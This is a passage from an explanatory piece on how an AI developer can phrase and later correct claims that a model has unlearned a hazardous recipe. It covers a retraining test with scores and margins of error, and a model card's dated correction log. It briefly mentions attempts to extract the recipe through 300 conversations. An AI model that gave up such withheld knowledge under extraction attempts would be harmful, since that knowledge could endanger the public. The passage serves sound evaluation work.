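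More testing could justify a stronger statement. Suppose the developer retrains a copy of the model on half of the Velstrin facts and asks it 400 questions about the other half. The copy scores 28%, and a comparable model that never learned about Velstrin scores 27% after the same retraining, with a margin of error of about six percentage points on the difference. The developer could then report that retraining recovered no detectable knowledge, but that the test could have missed an advantage of up to about seven points.

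The developer should also correct the statement when new evidence appears. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes at the top of the Astra card. Six days after publication, it expanded the card's account of its alignment tests to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Later in September, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. If somebody gets the Velstrin recipe out of version 2.1 next month, the record of 300 failed conversations will still be accurate, but the developer will have to withdraw any claim that the model had lost the recipe.
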